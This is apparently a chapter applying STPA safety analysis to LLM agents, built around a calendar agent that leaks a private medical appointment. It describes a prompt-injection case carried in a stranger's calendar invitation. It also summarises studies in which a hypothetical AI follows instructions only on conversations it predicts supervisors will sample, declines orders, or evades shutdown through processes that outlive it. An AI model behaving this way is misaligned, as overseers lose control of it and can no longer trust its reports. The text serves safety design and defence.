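The user also lacks the feedback needed to exercise their authority. Only the user can permit the agent to reveal a private detail, but in the example the agent asks only about the new time, so the user has no chance to give or refuse that permission. The example also includes no command to stop the agent or undo a change.

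The user and the agent both control the calendar, and they can interfere with each other. The agent starts after every edit, so a user who makes two edits in quick succession may start it working on a conflict that the second edit was about to remove. Finally, a job applicant whose name appears in an event title has no arrow in the diagram. The system handles information about the applicant, but the applicant has no way to object through it.

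Working from the agent's responsibilities reveals another gap. The agent must keep private information out of its emails, so it needs to know which details each recipient may see. The listing tool returns the details of every event, but the basic design doesn't mark any of them as private. The agent has to infer from the words "STD treatment appointment" that Bob should not read them.

### Substitutes for a process model that nobody can read

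A brake computer's process model is a set of variables that an engineer can print out. An analyst can learn about a pilot's process model by reading training manuals and procedures and by asking the pilot. A language model's knowledge and whatever serves as its decision rule are stored in billions of learned numbers, so analysts have to rely on other evidence.

The simplest substitute is the *context window*, the text the model has in front of it at a given turn. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. Anyone with access to the logs can read it and ask the Handbook's questions about feedback: does the necessary information exist, did it arrive, and was it correct? *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies similar reasoning to software that monitors coding agents, noting that a monitor that sees only an agent's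 replies has a "narrower process model" than one that also sees the prompts.

For the calendar agent, this substitute can explain some failures but not others. The context window contained the appointment's title and the user's consent to the new time, but no label indicating who may know about the appointment. This is missing feedback, which the designers can supply. If the title had been labeled "private" and the agent had leaked it anyway, the window would not explain why. The Handbook classifies such a failure as correct feedback that the controller misinterprets or ignores, but reading the window cannot show which happened.

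*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* places an AI controller's process model in what the AI has learned from training, rather than in the context window. The two views are compatible because the Handbook includes in the process model beliefs about both the current state of a process and how the process behaves. The window mostly supplies the current state, such as Bob's meeting at twelve, while training supplies general expectations, such as how colleagues react to a medical detail.

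The context window also mixes commands and feedback, while the diagram separates them. Doshi and colleagues note that once a tool's output joins the context, it can influence all the reasoning that follows. Suppose a stranger sends a calendar invitation containing a prompt injection, an instruction to email the week's schedule to an outside address. The stranger has no authority over the agent, so the diagram should show the text as an input through the calendar. A control arrow from the stranger to the agent would hide the flaw by showing the stranger as a legitimate controller.

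Another approach is to treat the model as a black box and constrain its outputs. Doshi and colleagues propose that software outside the agent intercept each tool call and check it before it runs. The analyst then doesn't need to know why the agent would email private details to Bob, only that the email will be blocked. Doshi and colleagues accept that this may make the agent less autonomous and less useful. In the diagram, the checking software is a new controller between the agent and its tools. Its process model consists of labels on data, which people can read and correct, but a wrong label will mislead the checker just as a false signal misled the Mars lander. The approach also helps only with hazards that the checker can recognise in a tool call, and a sentence that hints at an illness is much harder to check than a recipient's address.

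### Describing a learned controller from tests

The remaining substitute is to describe the controller by how it behaves in tests. The most explicit attempt is *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement learning paper on analysing a drone whose neural network turns sensor readings directly into movements. The drone has no separate modules for navigation or obstacle avoidance that an analyst could draw.

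They keep the first step of STPA but replace the control diagram with a division of the mission into phases. They train the network on the whole mission and test it on each phase separately. They identify UCAs and loss scenarios largely through experiments, adding wind, sensor noise or delays and recording what goes wrong. They use the findings to limit where the drone may fly and to adjust training by changing rewards or adding practice.

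The demonstration uses a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its mission has three phases (take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing), and the published results cover obstacle avoidance.

| Condition | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| One tree, no wind | 100% |
| One tree, wind of 4.5 metres per second | 95% |
| One tree, wind of 9 metres per second | 55% |
| One tree, wind of 18 metres per second | 40% |
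| Three trees, no wind | 90% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength. They conclude that the drone is safe in wind of up to 4.5 metres per second around obstacles like those in its training.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a worst-case method. Even in still air, the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres. It didn't crash, but violating this distance is the first hazard on their list. They ran only 20 trials per condition, so a 95% success rate means one trial failed in a condition they call safe. They planned further training in stronger wind but report no results from it. They acknowledge that their tests reveal correlations, not causes, and may miss some loss scenarios.

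Dropping the control diagram also left the analysis with no place for an operator who could call the drone back, or for whoever decides to fly on a windy day. Dropping it would be a poor choice for the calendar agent, since most of the gaps described above lie between the agent and the people around it. It seems better to keep the diagram and use tests to fill in the model's box. The analyst could divide the agent's job into reading the calendar, choosing a solution and wording the email, and then vary the inputs to each part. One test might replace the explicit title with the name of a clinic, and another might translate the title.

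Tests of language also generalise less well than tests of wind. Results at wind speeds of 4.5 and 9 metres per second help predict what happens at 7, because 7 lies between them on a scale. There is no such scale for event titles, so an agent that keeps ten sensitive titles private may still reveal an eleventh.

The substitutes serve different purposes, so an analyst can combine them. Reading the context window takes the least work and shows what information was missing. Tests show what the model tends to do with the information it has. Neither is enough when even one occurrence of an outcome would be unacceptable, so in that case the designers need a constraint outside the model.

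### When the model reports on itself

Asking the model may not fill the gap. An agent's explanation of why it moved a meeting is usually fluent, but it is another output of the component under analysis and may not describe what produced the action. In the diagram, the explanation belongs on a feedback arrow, and analysts using STPA never assume that feedback is accurate. The Handbook describes a sensor that correctly reports zero wheel speed because the wheels have locked, while the aircraft is still sliding along the runway.

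*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes how such reports can mislead without any deceit. A coding agent submits its changes with a rationale, which the human reviewer reads before or alongside the code. The reviewer then tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. The paper stresses that time pressure isn't the cause and that careful reviewers are affected too. This point comes from a companion method that studies how ordinary variations in work combine, but it translates directly into STPA terms as a reviewer getting their process model from the thing under review.

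Deliberate deception is the harder case. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. Supervisors check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario, the agent predicts which conversations they will sample and follows its instructions only on those. The samples look fine, so the supervisors see no reason to intervene, and checking more samples of the same kind would not necessarily help. The supervisors also hear about threats from other sources and can compare these with the agent's flags. This second feedback path is slower and patchier, but the agent has less influence over it.

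The diagram should therefore show the model's account and any independent evidence as separate arrows. When the calendar agent reports that it has moved the meeting and told Bob, the user can check this against the calendar and the sent mail folder. A second language model that summarises those records is not fully independent. The June 2026 analysis of coding agents notes that developers already recognise possible collusion between a monitoring model and the model it monitors. It also lists as a hazard any arrangement in which only automated components filter the monitoring data before a person sees it.

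### Developer, deployer and regulator

An analyst can extend the calendar diagram upwards, although Doshi and colleagues do not. The deployer, the company that offers the agent, chooses the model, writes the standing instructions, grants access to tools and can withdraw the agent. It needs logs and complaints to make these decisions. The developer trains and replaces the underlying model and needs reports of failures. If the developer is an outside supplier, it has no authority over the deployer, so the two stand side by side and each controls part of the agent's behaviour. A regulator stands above both, sets rules and needs reports of incidents.

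Two STAMP-based studies of loss of control, in which people can no longer keep an AI system within safe limits, show how far analysts have modelled these upper levels. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, covers a single loop in which people supervise a process that contains an AI, and only while the system is in operation. It does not treat managers, regulators or AI systems as controllers, and it excludes people who decide with AI assistance and interactions between several AI systems.

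The study identifies what could go wrong in each part of that loop. The supervisors' decision rule may be inadequate because regulation lags behind the technology, because they depend on the system too much to switch it off, or because they react more slowly than it acts. Their process model may be wrong about the AI's goals or abilities, or out of date because conditions have changed. The AI may fail to carry out a command because it has other goals or ranks them differently. Commands and feedback may arrive late or distorted. The AI might also manipulate the mechanism that checks who is giving the commands.

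In these scenarios, the fault can lie in the supervisors' order rather than the agent's disobedience. In the intelligence example, the supervisors order the agent to flag every conversation containing a certain term. The agent does not comply because it predicts that this would overwhelm the human staff with false alarms. The supervisors, whose process model lacks this prediction, force the change through and make it more likely that staff miss a real threat. A diagram that assumed obedience to be safe could not represent this hazard. The study calls its list of causes preliminary and doesn't compare its framework with others.

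*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, from June 2026, analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. Its control structure has three controllers: a safety and security oversight team, a software engineer and the agent itself. The main controlled process is the company's codebase. Only two of the seven control actions belong to the agent, writing code and running commands, so most of the analysis is about what people do and when. The engineer can instruct the agent by chat, change its permissions or shut it down. The oversight team can also shut it down, or replace its output with that of a trusted model.

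Its main worked example is a shutdown that comes too late, after the agent has produced something harmful. The oversight team may have understood the danger but had to wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may have sat in a queue. The public documents suggest that such a delay is plausible. Where they give a figure, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. Review that late may be tolerable for code that still has to pass other checks, but it would be useless for the calendar agent, whose email arrives in seconds.

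The study sorts about 250 loss scenarios into 35 general types. Besides delay, they include too much trust after a good record, several controllers who each assume that another is watching, and feedback that is false or measures the wrong thing. In others, a shutdown command may fail because the agent has to cooperate in its own shutdown, or because it has started other processes that keep running after it stops. The study didn't check whether any of this happens in a real company or rank the types by likelihood or severity.

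The June diagram stops at the oversight team, so neither study applies the four steps to a regulator as a controller. The June study gets closer with another method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, which looks for incomplete control loops in documents that describe how a system should work. It found four control actions for which the public record names nobody responsible:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
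- assessing catastrophic risk and writing the quarterly summaries that Californian law requires;
- pausing or restricting a model that has lost the company's confidence;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which the same law requires within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

The documents name someone who can allow temporary use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the equivalent power to restrict it. As the study acknowledges, the companies may have such people and not say so, and only someone with inside access could tell. The calendar agent's deployer can likewise check its own diagram for a person who is allowed to switch the agent off and for the feedback that would prompt them to do it.

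## Finding unsafe control actions and their causes

The third step of an STPA, the search for unsafe control actions, is the most orderly because analysts ask the same four questions about every control action in the diagram. In the fourth step, they work out why a controller would act unsafely, which takes much more judgement.

### The parts of an unsafe control action

The four questions are whether a hazard could follow if the controller withholds the action, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to write each resulting unsafe control action (UCA) as a sentence with five parts. This table shows those parts for the leak in the calendar example.

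| Part | What it states | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The controller | The agent |
| Type | Which of the four ways applies | provides |
| Control action | The command, as named in the control structure | the update email |
| Context | The conditions that make the action unsafe | when its text reveals a private detail to someone who is not entitled to know it |
| Link | The hazard that can follow | [H-1] |

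The context has to state what is actually true when the controller acts. The Handbook warns against two mistakes here. "The agent sends an email that embarrasses the user" gives the result instead of the conditions, so nobody could turn it into a usable requirement. "The agent sends an email because it believes Bob already knows" gives the agent's belief, which is a possible cause and belongs in the fourth step.

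### Twelve slots for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues go from losses to requirements without writing UCAs in this form, so the UCAs below extend their example. A first pass can use four control actions: the user makes a request, the user confirms the change the agent proposes, the agent updates events, and the agent sends emails. Making a request here means adding or editing an event, since every edit starts the agent.

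Four actions and four types give 16 slots to fill. The duration type applies only to continuous actions, such as pressing a brake. All four calendar actions are one-off, so the duration type doesn't apply to them, which leaves 12 slots.

| Control action | Withheld | Given | Given at the wrong time |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | The user does not enter a commitment that clashes with a meeting [H-4] | The user gives an event a revealing title when the agent passes titles on [H-1] | The user makes a second edit while the agent is still acting on the first [H-2, H-3] |
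| User's confirmation | The user does not answer when a clash is about to begin [H-4] | The user approves a change when the email about it will reveal a private detail [H-1] | The user approves after another event has taken the proposed slot [H-4] |
| Agent's event update | The agent leaves both events in place when they clash [H-4] | The agent moves a meeting when the user needs it to stay [H-3] | The agent moves a meeting before the user has answered [H-3] |
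| Agent's email | The agent sends no email when it has moved a meeting [H-2] | The agent sends an email when its text reveals a private detail [H-1] | The agent sends the email after attendees have set off for the old time [H-2] |

The table refers to H-4, which was not among the hazards from the first step. If the agent does nothing about a clash, the user is still due in two places at noon, but H-1 to H-3 do not apply because nobody has leaked anything, the attendees' details are correct, and no event has moved. Leveson and Thomas say that a UCA without a hazard may mean that the list of hazards is incomplete, and that the analyst should go back and extend it. The new entry might read "H-4: The calendar system leaves the user with two events at the same time. [L-3]"

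Written out in full, five of the UCAs are:

- UCA-1: The agent does not provide the update email when it has moved an event that other people attend. [H-2]
- UCA-2: The agent provides the update email when its text reveals a private detail to someone who is not entitled to know it. [H-1]
- UCA-3: The agent provides the update email too late, after attendees have set off for the original time. [H-2]
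- UCA-4: The agent provides an event update when the user needs the event to stay where it is. [H-3]
- UCA-5: The user provides confirmation when the email about the change will reveal a private detail. [H-1]

UCA-5 treats the user as a controller like any other, as the Handbook recommends, without blaming them. Inverting the UCA gives the constraint that the user must not confirm a change whose email reveals a private detail. The user can comply only if the agent shows them the email first, so the designers must require the agent to do that. Some inversions work less well. For the revealing title in the first row, inversion would require users to disguise their medical appointments, and it would be better to solve that problem elsewhere in the system.

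A slot is a place to look for UCAs, so it can yield several or none. Analysts should also check the slots they have dismissed. For example, the duration slot would apply if the user could give a standing permission, such as "always tell my team why", because the user might leave it in force too long. An analyst could also treat granting and revoking the permission as two one-off actions, in which case the fault is revoking it too late. Leveson and Thomas accept either treatment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also leaves the duration column empty in its table for a coding agent, where the engineer's chat commands are one of the control actions. The paper splits the timing column into "too early" and "too late", which makes it harder to consider one and forget the other.

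### How the count grows

Each additional one-off action adds three slots. The table above leaves out the agent's request for the list of events, which would bring the total to 15. This request is worth adding because one of its UCAs is requesting the full details of every event when the agent needs only the times. Three more tools, for booking rooms, cancelling events and reading replies, would make 24 slots. If Bob has the same agent and uses it in the same way, there are 48, not counting messages between the two agents.

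*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* gives an example of a system with five components and 20 control actions, which can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. These numbers are manageable. Ordinary software can list the blank entries, and the tool that Tetteh and colleagues built does this automatically, but a person or program still has to fill them in.

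As a system gains tools, the number of contexts grows faster than the number of slots. Each slot concerns a single action, but the GitHub leak required two, reading a private file and then publishing its contents. Six tools form 30 ordered pairs of different tools, and 12 tools form 132. STPA can represent such a sequence by putting the earlier call into the context, as in "when the text came from a private file", but the analyst has to think of it. Doshi and colleagues point out that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easy to add tools whose interactions are hard to foresee. A developer can add a tool in minutes and so make a weeks-long analysis out of date.

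### An early case: questions about military orders

In January 2024, Schulker listed 17 unsafe control actions for a question-answering system for military planners. The loss to be prevented is a planning decision based on faulty information. The system uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An embedding model first converts text into lists of numbers, which the retrieval component uses to compare passages by meaning.

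| Part of the system | Number of UCAs | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding model | 3 | It represents text incorrectly, late or not at all |
| Retrieval | 4 | It returns irrelevant records, misses relevant ones, returns them late or returns none |
| Language model | 4 | It gives an untrue answer, a late one or none, or reveals information it was not meant to share |
| Whole system and its interfaces | 5 | It admits unauthorised people, answers late, gives answers that are hard to use, or fails to pass on a question or an answer |
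| Human | 1 | The person does not oversee the output |

Only four of the 17 concern the language model itself. A team that tested only the model would not discover that retrieval had missed the relevant page of an order, even though the planner would get a wrong answer.

Schulker then compared the UCAs with the kinds of metrics available for language models. Some kinds had no bearing on the losses in question. The literature of early 2024 also offered no help in measuring cyber and information security risks, such as access by unauthorised people or disclosure of information that the model should not share. The comparison shows that a list of UCAs can reveal what a set of tests leaves unmeasured. For security analysis, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) have since proposed using wargames to carry out STPA-Sec, in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*.

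The 17 entries only roughly follow the Handbook's rules. Only one, the failure to retrieve relevant records "when ones exist", states its context explicitly, and "too late" has no deadline. Whether an embedding model issues control actions is also debatable, since it converts data and has no authority over anything. An analyst who treats the answer as feedback to the planner would write UCAs for the planner's decisions, such as issuing an order when the answer behind it is wrong. The faults in embedding and retrieval would then appear as causes in the fourth step. Schulker's arrangement usefully gives each software component its own constraint, but it includes only one UCA for the human and none for the decision that produces the loss.

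### Where the guide words fit badly

Of those 17 UCAs, eight describe something that is withheld, four describe something that comes late, and five describe something that is provided. Only two concern the content of the model's answer, which may be untrue or reveal too much. A wrong date, an invented regiment and an order that headquarters has since cancelled would all count as "non-factual".

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action "provably complete", and at that level it is hard to disagree. A controller either gives an action or doesn't, and an action it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But for a language model, most of the interesting failures fall under "provides". The output is open-ended text, so false, leaked, biased and manipulated answers all go in that one category. An analyst who writes down one of them may think the category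 is covered.

The Handbook divides this type further. It tells analysts to consider contexts in which the action is never safe and, where a command carries a quantity, whether that quantity is too large, too small or in the wrong direction. This scheme suits brakes because braking force lies on a scale. It can be stretched to cover the calendar agent's email, which can include too much (the reason for the change), include too little (no new location) or go to the wrong person. But a false statement doesn't fit naturally into the scheme, because an email that gives the new time as four o'clock when the meeting is at three still contains the right amount of information and reaches the right people.

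Paraphrasing the type can make an unsafe control action even easier to miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes the type as giving a control action when it is unnecessary. An analyst using that wording could miss the leak in the email about Bob's meeting, because the email was necessary and the harm came from what it said.

Analysts can recover the detail by splitting the slot according to content. For the agent's email, the split might look like this:

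| Content | UCA | Link |
|---|---|---|
| False | The agent provides the update email when the time in its text differs from the time in the calendar | H-2 |
| Leaked | The agent provides the update email when its text reveals a private detail to someone who is not entitled to know it | H-1 |
| Biased | The agent provides emails asking junior staff to move when senior staff could move as easily | None yet |

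The biased email doesn't correspond to any listed hazard, so the analyst has to return to the first step and decide whether unequal treatment is a loss. The table deliberately omits manipulated content because it is a cause of unsafe control actions (UCAs). For example, if an attacker's instruction makes the agent send the user's schedule to a stranger, the UCA is the leak and the instruction is its cause. A separate row for manipulated content would count the same UCA twice.

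The other way to split is by context. The analyst keeps the action fixed and varies the circumstances, such as whether the recipient is an attendee, someone the event only mentions or an outsider, and whether the user has agreed to reveal the detail. The same sentence about a clinic may be harmless in an email to a spouse but a serious leak in an email to a manager. The Handbook allows almost any relevant condition in the context, including earlier actions and the values a command contains, so this split needs no change to the method.

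Both splits add work, since three kinds of content and three kinds of recipient turn one slot into nine, and the whole calendar analysis had only 12. They also remove the guarantee of completeness. The four types of unsafe control action cover every case by logic, but a list of content types is a taxonomy someone chose and can miss cases. This one has no row for an email that is true, discreet and fair but commits the user to paying for lunch. Rismani and colleagues list complex outputs among the traits of AI that require changes to STPA, and note that the difficulty varies from one kind of AI to another. The difficulty is small for a program that outputs one number and large for one that writes prose.

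Splitting a slot seems sensible only where the pieces would need different constraints. Software can compare the time in an email with the time in the calendar, but it cannot recognise every private detail as easily, so the false email and the leak should have separate UCAs. Wrong times and wrong room numbers can probably share one.

### From unsafe actions to loss scenarios

Besides the causes of UCAs, the Handbook calls for identifying scenarios in which a sound control action does not take effect. Analysts can easily forget these with a language model because they focus on what the model might do wrong. Suppose the agent sends Bob a correct and discreet email with the new time, but it lands in his spam folder. Bob then has outdated details, which is H-2, although the agent did nothing unsafe.

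Leveson and Thomas give four broad reasons why a UCA might occur: the controller breaks down, its decision rule is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe command, or its process model is wrong. A common flaw in the decision rule is assuming that an earlier action succeeded. The calendar agent might try to move a meeting, miss the error message, and tell everyone that the meeting has moved.

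If a scenario depends on bad feedback, the analyst also has to explain why the feedback is bad. The Handbook illustrates this with a brake computer that does not brake on landing because it still registers the aircraft as airborne. The first version of the scenario stops at "touchdown indication is not received" and is marked as unfinished. The finished version gives reasons, including wheels that skim over a wet runway without turning, a delay from signal filtering, and a broken sensor. Only the broken sensor is a failed part, and each cause would need a different remedy.

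STPA-Sec adds causes due to an attacker, who might fake the wheel speed signal, for example.

### Thomas's formal procedure

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, quotes a complaint that the scenario process "feels ad-hoc" compared with the one for UCAs, and sets out a stricter process. It starts from a UCA and generates four high-level scenarios, one for each part of the control loop, each consisting of two statements. The scenarios for UCA-2 are as follows.

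| Where the problem lies | First statement | Second statement |
|---|---|---|
| The controller | The agent sends an email that reveals the private detail | The agent's input correctly showed that the detail was private |
| The feedback | The agent's input did not adequately show that the detail was private | The detail was private |
| The control path | The agent does not put the detail in its email | Attendees receive an email containing it anyway |
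| The controlled process | Attendees do not receive an email containing the detail | They learn it anyway |

The last two rows cover cases where the agent acts correctly but the outcome is as bad as if it hadn't. In the control path, the email tool might automatically attach the details of the conflicting event. In the last row, colleagues might read the appointment's title in a shared calendar. This row fits machinery better than people, since an attendee who reads a calendar isn't malfunctioning. Neither scenario involves a mistake by the language model, so an analyst who thinks only about the model probably wouldn't look for them.

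Thomas then has the analyst propose high-level solutions before working out detailed causes, followed by more detailed scenarios and solutions. For the Mars Polar Lander, the high-level feedback scenario is that the lander is in the air but the touchdown signal does not show this. The analyst can already propose checking the signal against the radar altimeter. To find the detailed cause, the analyst assumes that the sensor works as specified. If a working sensor reports touchdown, it must have detected vibration above its threshold. The analyst can now ask the engineers what could shake the legs while the lander is still in the air. They might answer that deploying the legs or the parachute could.

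Looking for solutions early is particularly useful with a language model, because the detailed causes of its behavior may never be found. The two statements also help with a difficulty from the second step, which is that nobody can separate a model's beliefs from its decision rule. To tell the controller scenario from the feedback scenario, the analyst only needs to check whether the logged context window contained the relevant fact.

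It is not always clear whether the problem lies in the controller or its feedback. The agent's input included the words "STD treatment appointment". Most people would see at once that this is private, which suggests a controller problem, but the input had no explicit privacy label, which suggests a feedback problem. The classification depends on whether the input adequately indicated that the information was private. An analyst can reasonably record both scenarios, because the remedies differ.

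A calendar analysis with one UCA per slot has 12 UCAs, so writing four scenarios for each produces 48 before anyone adds detail. Thomas reports that experts on a real project could supply causes for one high-level scenario in under 15 minutes. He says it is unclear whether the procedure takes longer overall than the old one. He lists 14 evaluations, in fields including aircraft, cars, spacecraft and nuclear power, and says each found critical scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. In one case, the procedure found catastrophic flaws in aircraft control systems after certification and shortly before operation.

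This is encouraging, though many of the evaluations are MIT theses or workshop talks, and Thomas took part in several of them. A second analysis of a system often finds something new whatever the method, so the result would be more convincing if it were compared with that of a team that had spent the same time on the older procedure. None of the 14 is identified as a system built on a language model.

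### Four causes of one leak

UCA-2, the email that reveals the medical appointment, can come about in at least four ways.

The listing tool returns the appointment without a label marking it as private, and the agent gives the appointment as the reason for moving the meeting. The analyst still has to explain why the label is missing. Doshi and colleagues give several reasons that apply to agents in general: labelling data by hand is costly, software that infers labels is unreliable, and the Model Context Protocol includes only minimal, optional annotations for tools.

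*Injected text.* A stranger sends the user an invitation whose description says that all notifications must include the full reason for any change. The agent reads it along with the other events and complies. The Handbook's causes don't quite fit this scenario. The calendar reported the invitation accurately, so the feedback isn't false like a faked wheel speed, and the stranger isn't a controller, so the text isn't an unsafe command from one. Thomas's procedure covers it under the controller, where the analyst considers other inputs that might conflict with or override the correct one. A privacy label alone may not prevent this leak, because the agent might follow the stranger's instruction despite the label.

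The user's request is ambiguous because the new event doesn't specify how to handle a clash or what the agent may tell colleagues about it. The user agrees only to the new time, but the agent takes this as agreement to the whole plan, including an explanatory email the user has never seen. The agent received correct feedback but inferred too much from it. The designers could have the agent ask separately about the email or show the user a draft.

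Showing the user a draft resolves the ambiguity but creates an opportunity for UCA-5. A user who has approved dozens of harmless drafts will probably start to approve them unread. Doshi and colleagues cite research finding that too many notifications lead to habituation and fatigue. The user's process model is then "these emails are always fine", which was true of the earlier drafts but not of this one. The analyst therefore keeps UCA-2 on the list even when users approve every email.

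These four headings are not yet scenarios. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single factors, which reduces the analysis to an FMEA and hides how the factors combine. A complete scenario for a version of the agent that shows drafts might read:

"The user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The calendar has no field for privacy, so the listing tool returns the appointment's title without marking it as private. The agent moves the meeting and drafts an email that gives the appointment as the reason. The user has approved 30 drafts this month without finding a problem and approves this one without reading it [UCA-5]. The agent sends the email to the attendees [UCA-2], who learn about the treatment [H-1]."

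Writing down the whole sequence lets the analyst see that the two weaknesses depend on each other. If the appointment had a label, the agent could ask only about emails that draw on private events, and a user who sees one such question a month is more likely to read it.

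## Turning the findings into runtime rules and tests

To prevent the unsafe control actions (UCAs) on the list, someone has to turn each one into a condition that software enforces while the agent runs, testers measure before release, or a person checks when the agent acts. With a language model, many of these conditions concern what a text means, which software is bad at judging.

### From a UCA to a constraint

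The usual way to write a rule is to invert the UCA. In the *STPA Handbook*, the UCA of an autobrake failing to brake during the landing roll becomes a requirement that it brake then. Braking too late becomes a requirement to brake within "TBD seconds" of touchdown, a number the engineers still have to choose. The calendar agent's UCAs invert the same way, and most also leave something to be decided.

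| UCA | Constraint | What the designers still need |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1, no email | The agent must send the update email when it has moved an event that other people attend | Nothing, since software can see both the move and the email |
| UCA-2, revealing email | The agent must not send the email when its text reveals a private detail to someone who is not entitled to know it | A way to tell which details are private, and from whom |
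| UCA-3, late email | The agent must send the email within a set time of the change | The time limit |
| UCA-4, unwanted move | The agent must not move an event when the user needs it to stay | A record of which events have to stay |

The constraint for UCA-4 is correct, but software cannot check it from the calendar alone because only the user knows which events matter. The designers could let the user pin an event, or make the agent ask before each move. The check then depends on a pin or an answer, and either may be wrong or out of date.

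Testers can also turn a constraint into a test. They set up the situation described in the UCA's context, watch for its control action, and pass the system if it meets the constraint. For UCA-2, a tester creates a private appointment that clashes with a meeting, lets the agent resolve the clash, and reads every email it sends.

### Two rules for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues wrote two requirements for the agent, prompt notification and no unauthorised private information, which cover UCA-1 to UCA-3. They refine each requirement into a rule that the checking software outside the agent applies to tool calls.

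The privacy requirement becomes an information-flow rule. Information flow control is an old security technique that labels each piece of data and uses the label to restrict where the data can go. Only people attending an event may see its details. Anything derived from private data is at least as private, and no email may contain data that its recipient isn't allowed to see. The user can change a label by confirming the change.

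Under this rule, the software does not need to recognise which titles are sensitive. Bob is not an attendee of the medical appointment, so its title must be kept from him whether it is "STD treatment appointment" or "dentist". He is an attendee of the work meeting, so the email may name that meeting.

The word "derived" makes the rule hard to apply, because the agent reads both events into one context window and any word of the email might derive from the appointment. Even the new time does, since the agent would not have suggested three o'clock without the clash. Read strictly, the rule stops every email about the change. The user's agreement to three o'clock could count as permission to share the time, though not the reason for it. Software could also try to work out which words came from which event, but it might get this wrong. Doshi and colleagues mention another option that seems cleaner,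 which is to mask unrelated events before the agent writes the email. The agent would then see only the meeting and its new time, so it could not reveal the appointment's title.

The notification requirement becomes a sequencing rule. After each update to an event, the agent's next calls must be one email to each attendee. This rule replaces "promptly" with "directly". It fixes the order of the calls but not the time between them, so UCA-3 still needs its time limit.

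In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that inspect each tool call before it runs and either allow or block it. Ray proves that such a gate cannot enforce the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". When the agent proposes the payment, the confirmation has not happened yet. Blocking the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it, and nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone through.

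For the calendar agent, a gate can block all other calls until the emails have gone out. But if the agent moves the meeting and then stops, there is no call to block, and Bob isn't notified. The designers could hold back the change until the emails are ready, or replace the two tools with one that both moves a meeting and notifies its attendees. They could also undo the change if no email follows, because a meeting, unlike a payment, can usually be moved back. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write a plan, which is verified before the first tool call. Before the calendar changes, such a check could reject a plan that leaves out the notification.

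The agent needs both rules. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a way to enforce the order and number of an agent's actions, but acknowledges that it does not cover a permitted call that carries a secret in its arguments. The email to Bob is such a call, and the sequencing rule requires it. The two rules can therefore conflict when one requires an email that the other blocks. The agent then has to rewrite the email without the secret, and the designers have to decide in advance what happens if it can't.

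### Block, require, allow or ask

Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four tiers.

| Tier | What happens | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Software refuses the action | Private data may not flow into an email |
| Mustlist | Software requires the action | One email goes to each attendee after every update |
| Allowlist | The action proceeds without a question | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no approval of its necessity |
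| Confirmation | The user decides | The user must approve private information in an email |

The tiers let developers choose how much the agent may do alone. Doshi and colleagues offer several settings without recommending one, and two of them show how the choice can go wrong. The most conservative bans email once the agent has listed the events. The agent has to list events to find a clash, so it could never tell anyone about a change, which breaks the notification requirement. A more relaxed setting requires confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company. Used alone, it would have let the agent disclose the medical appointment, because the recipients were colleagues.

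Developers can assign the tiers by hand for three tools, but software that assigns them case by case makes many mistakes. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor that chooses whether to allow a plan, block it, ask the user to confirm it or ask the agent to revise it. On 128 synthetic cases, the monitor chose correctly 64% of the time, which was still 27 percentage points better than fixed rules alone.

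### Labels for tools and data

The privacy rule needs labels while the agent is running, so Doshi and colleagues propose making them compulsory in the Model Context Protocol. Each tool would declare at least what it can do (such as read, write or execute), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted.

The labels are key-value pairs. An event title might carry "private" under the key "confidentiality", and "yes", "no" or "unsure" under a key for personally identifiable information. Software could then block private data from flowing to any tool that writes to the outside world, and ask the user about the "unsure" cases. The trust label would let the software treat the text of the stranger's invitation as untrusted, regardless of its content.

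Someone has to supply these labels truthfully. Doshi and colleagues expect companies to trust the labels on their own tools, but think an open market of tools would need trusted vendors or certification. Even an honest supplier may mislabel some data. For example, the maker of a calendar tool can declare that event descriptions are usually public to attendees, but doesn't know what users will type into them.

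### What the Alloy check establishes

To show that the approach is feasible, Doshi and colleagues described it in Alloy, a language for modelling systems in logic. Their model contains the agent's steps, its tools, and the labelled messages between them. It defines a leak as private data reaching a tool not authorised to receive it. It also includes mitigations, such as requiring the user to confirm certain calls first.

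The Alloy Analyzer then searched for a sequence of steps that ends in a leak. Without the rules, it quickly found one in which private data entered an external email, but with them it found none. The rules did not prevent leaks simply by blocking everything, since they still allowed harmless sequences such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants.

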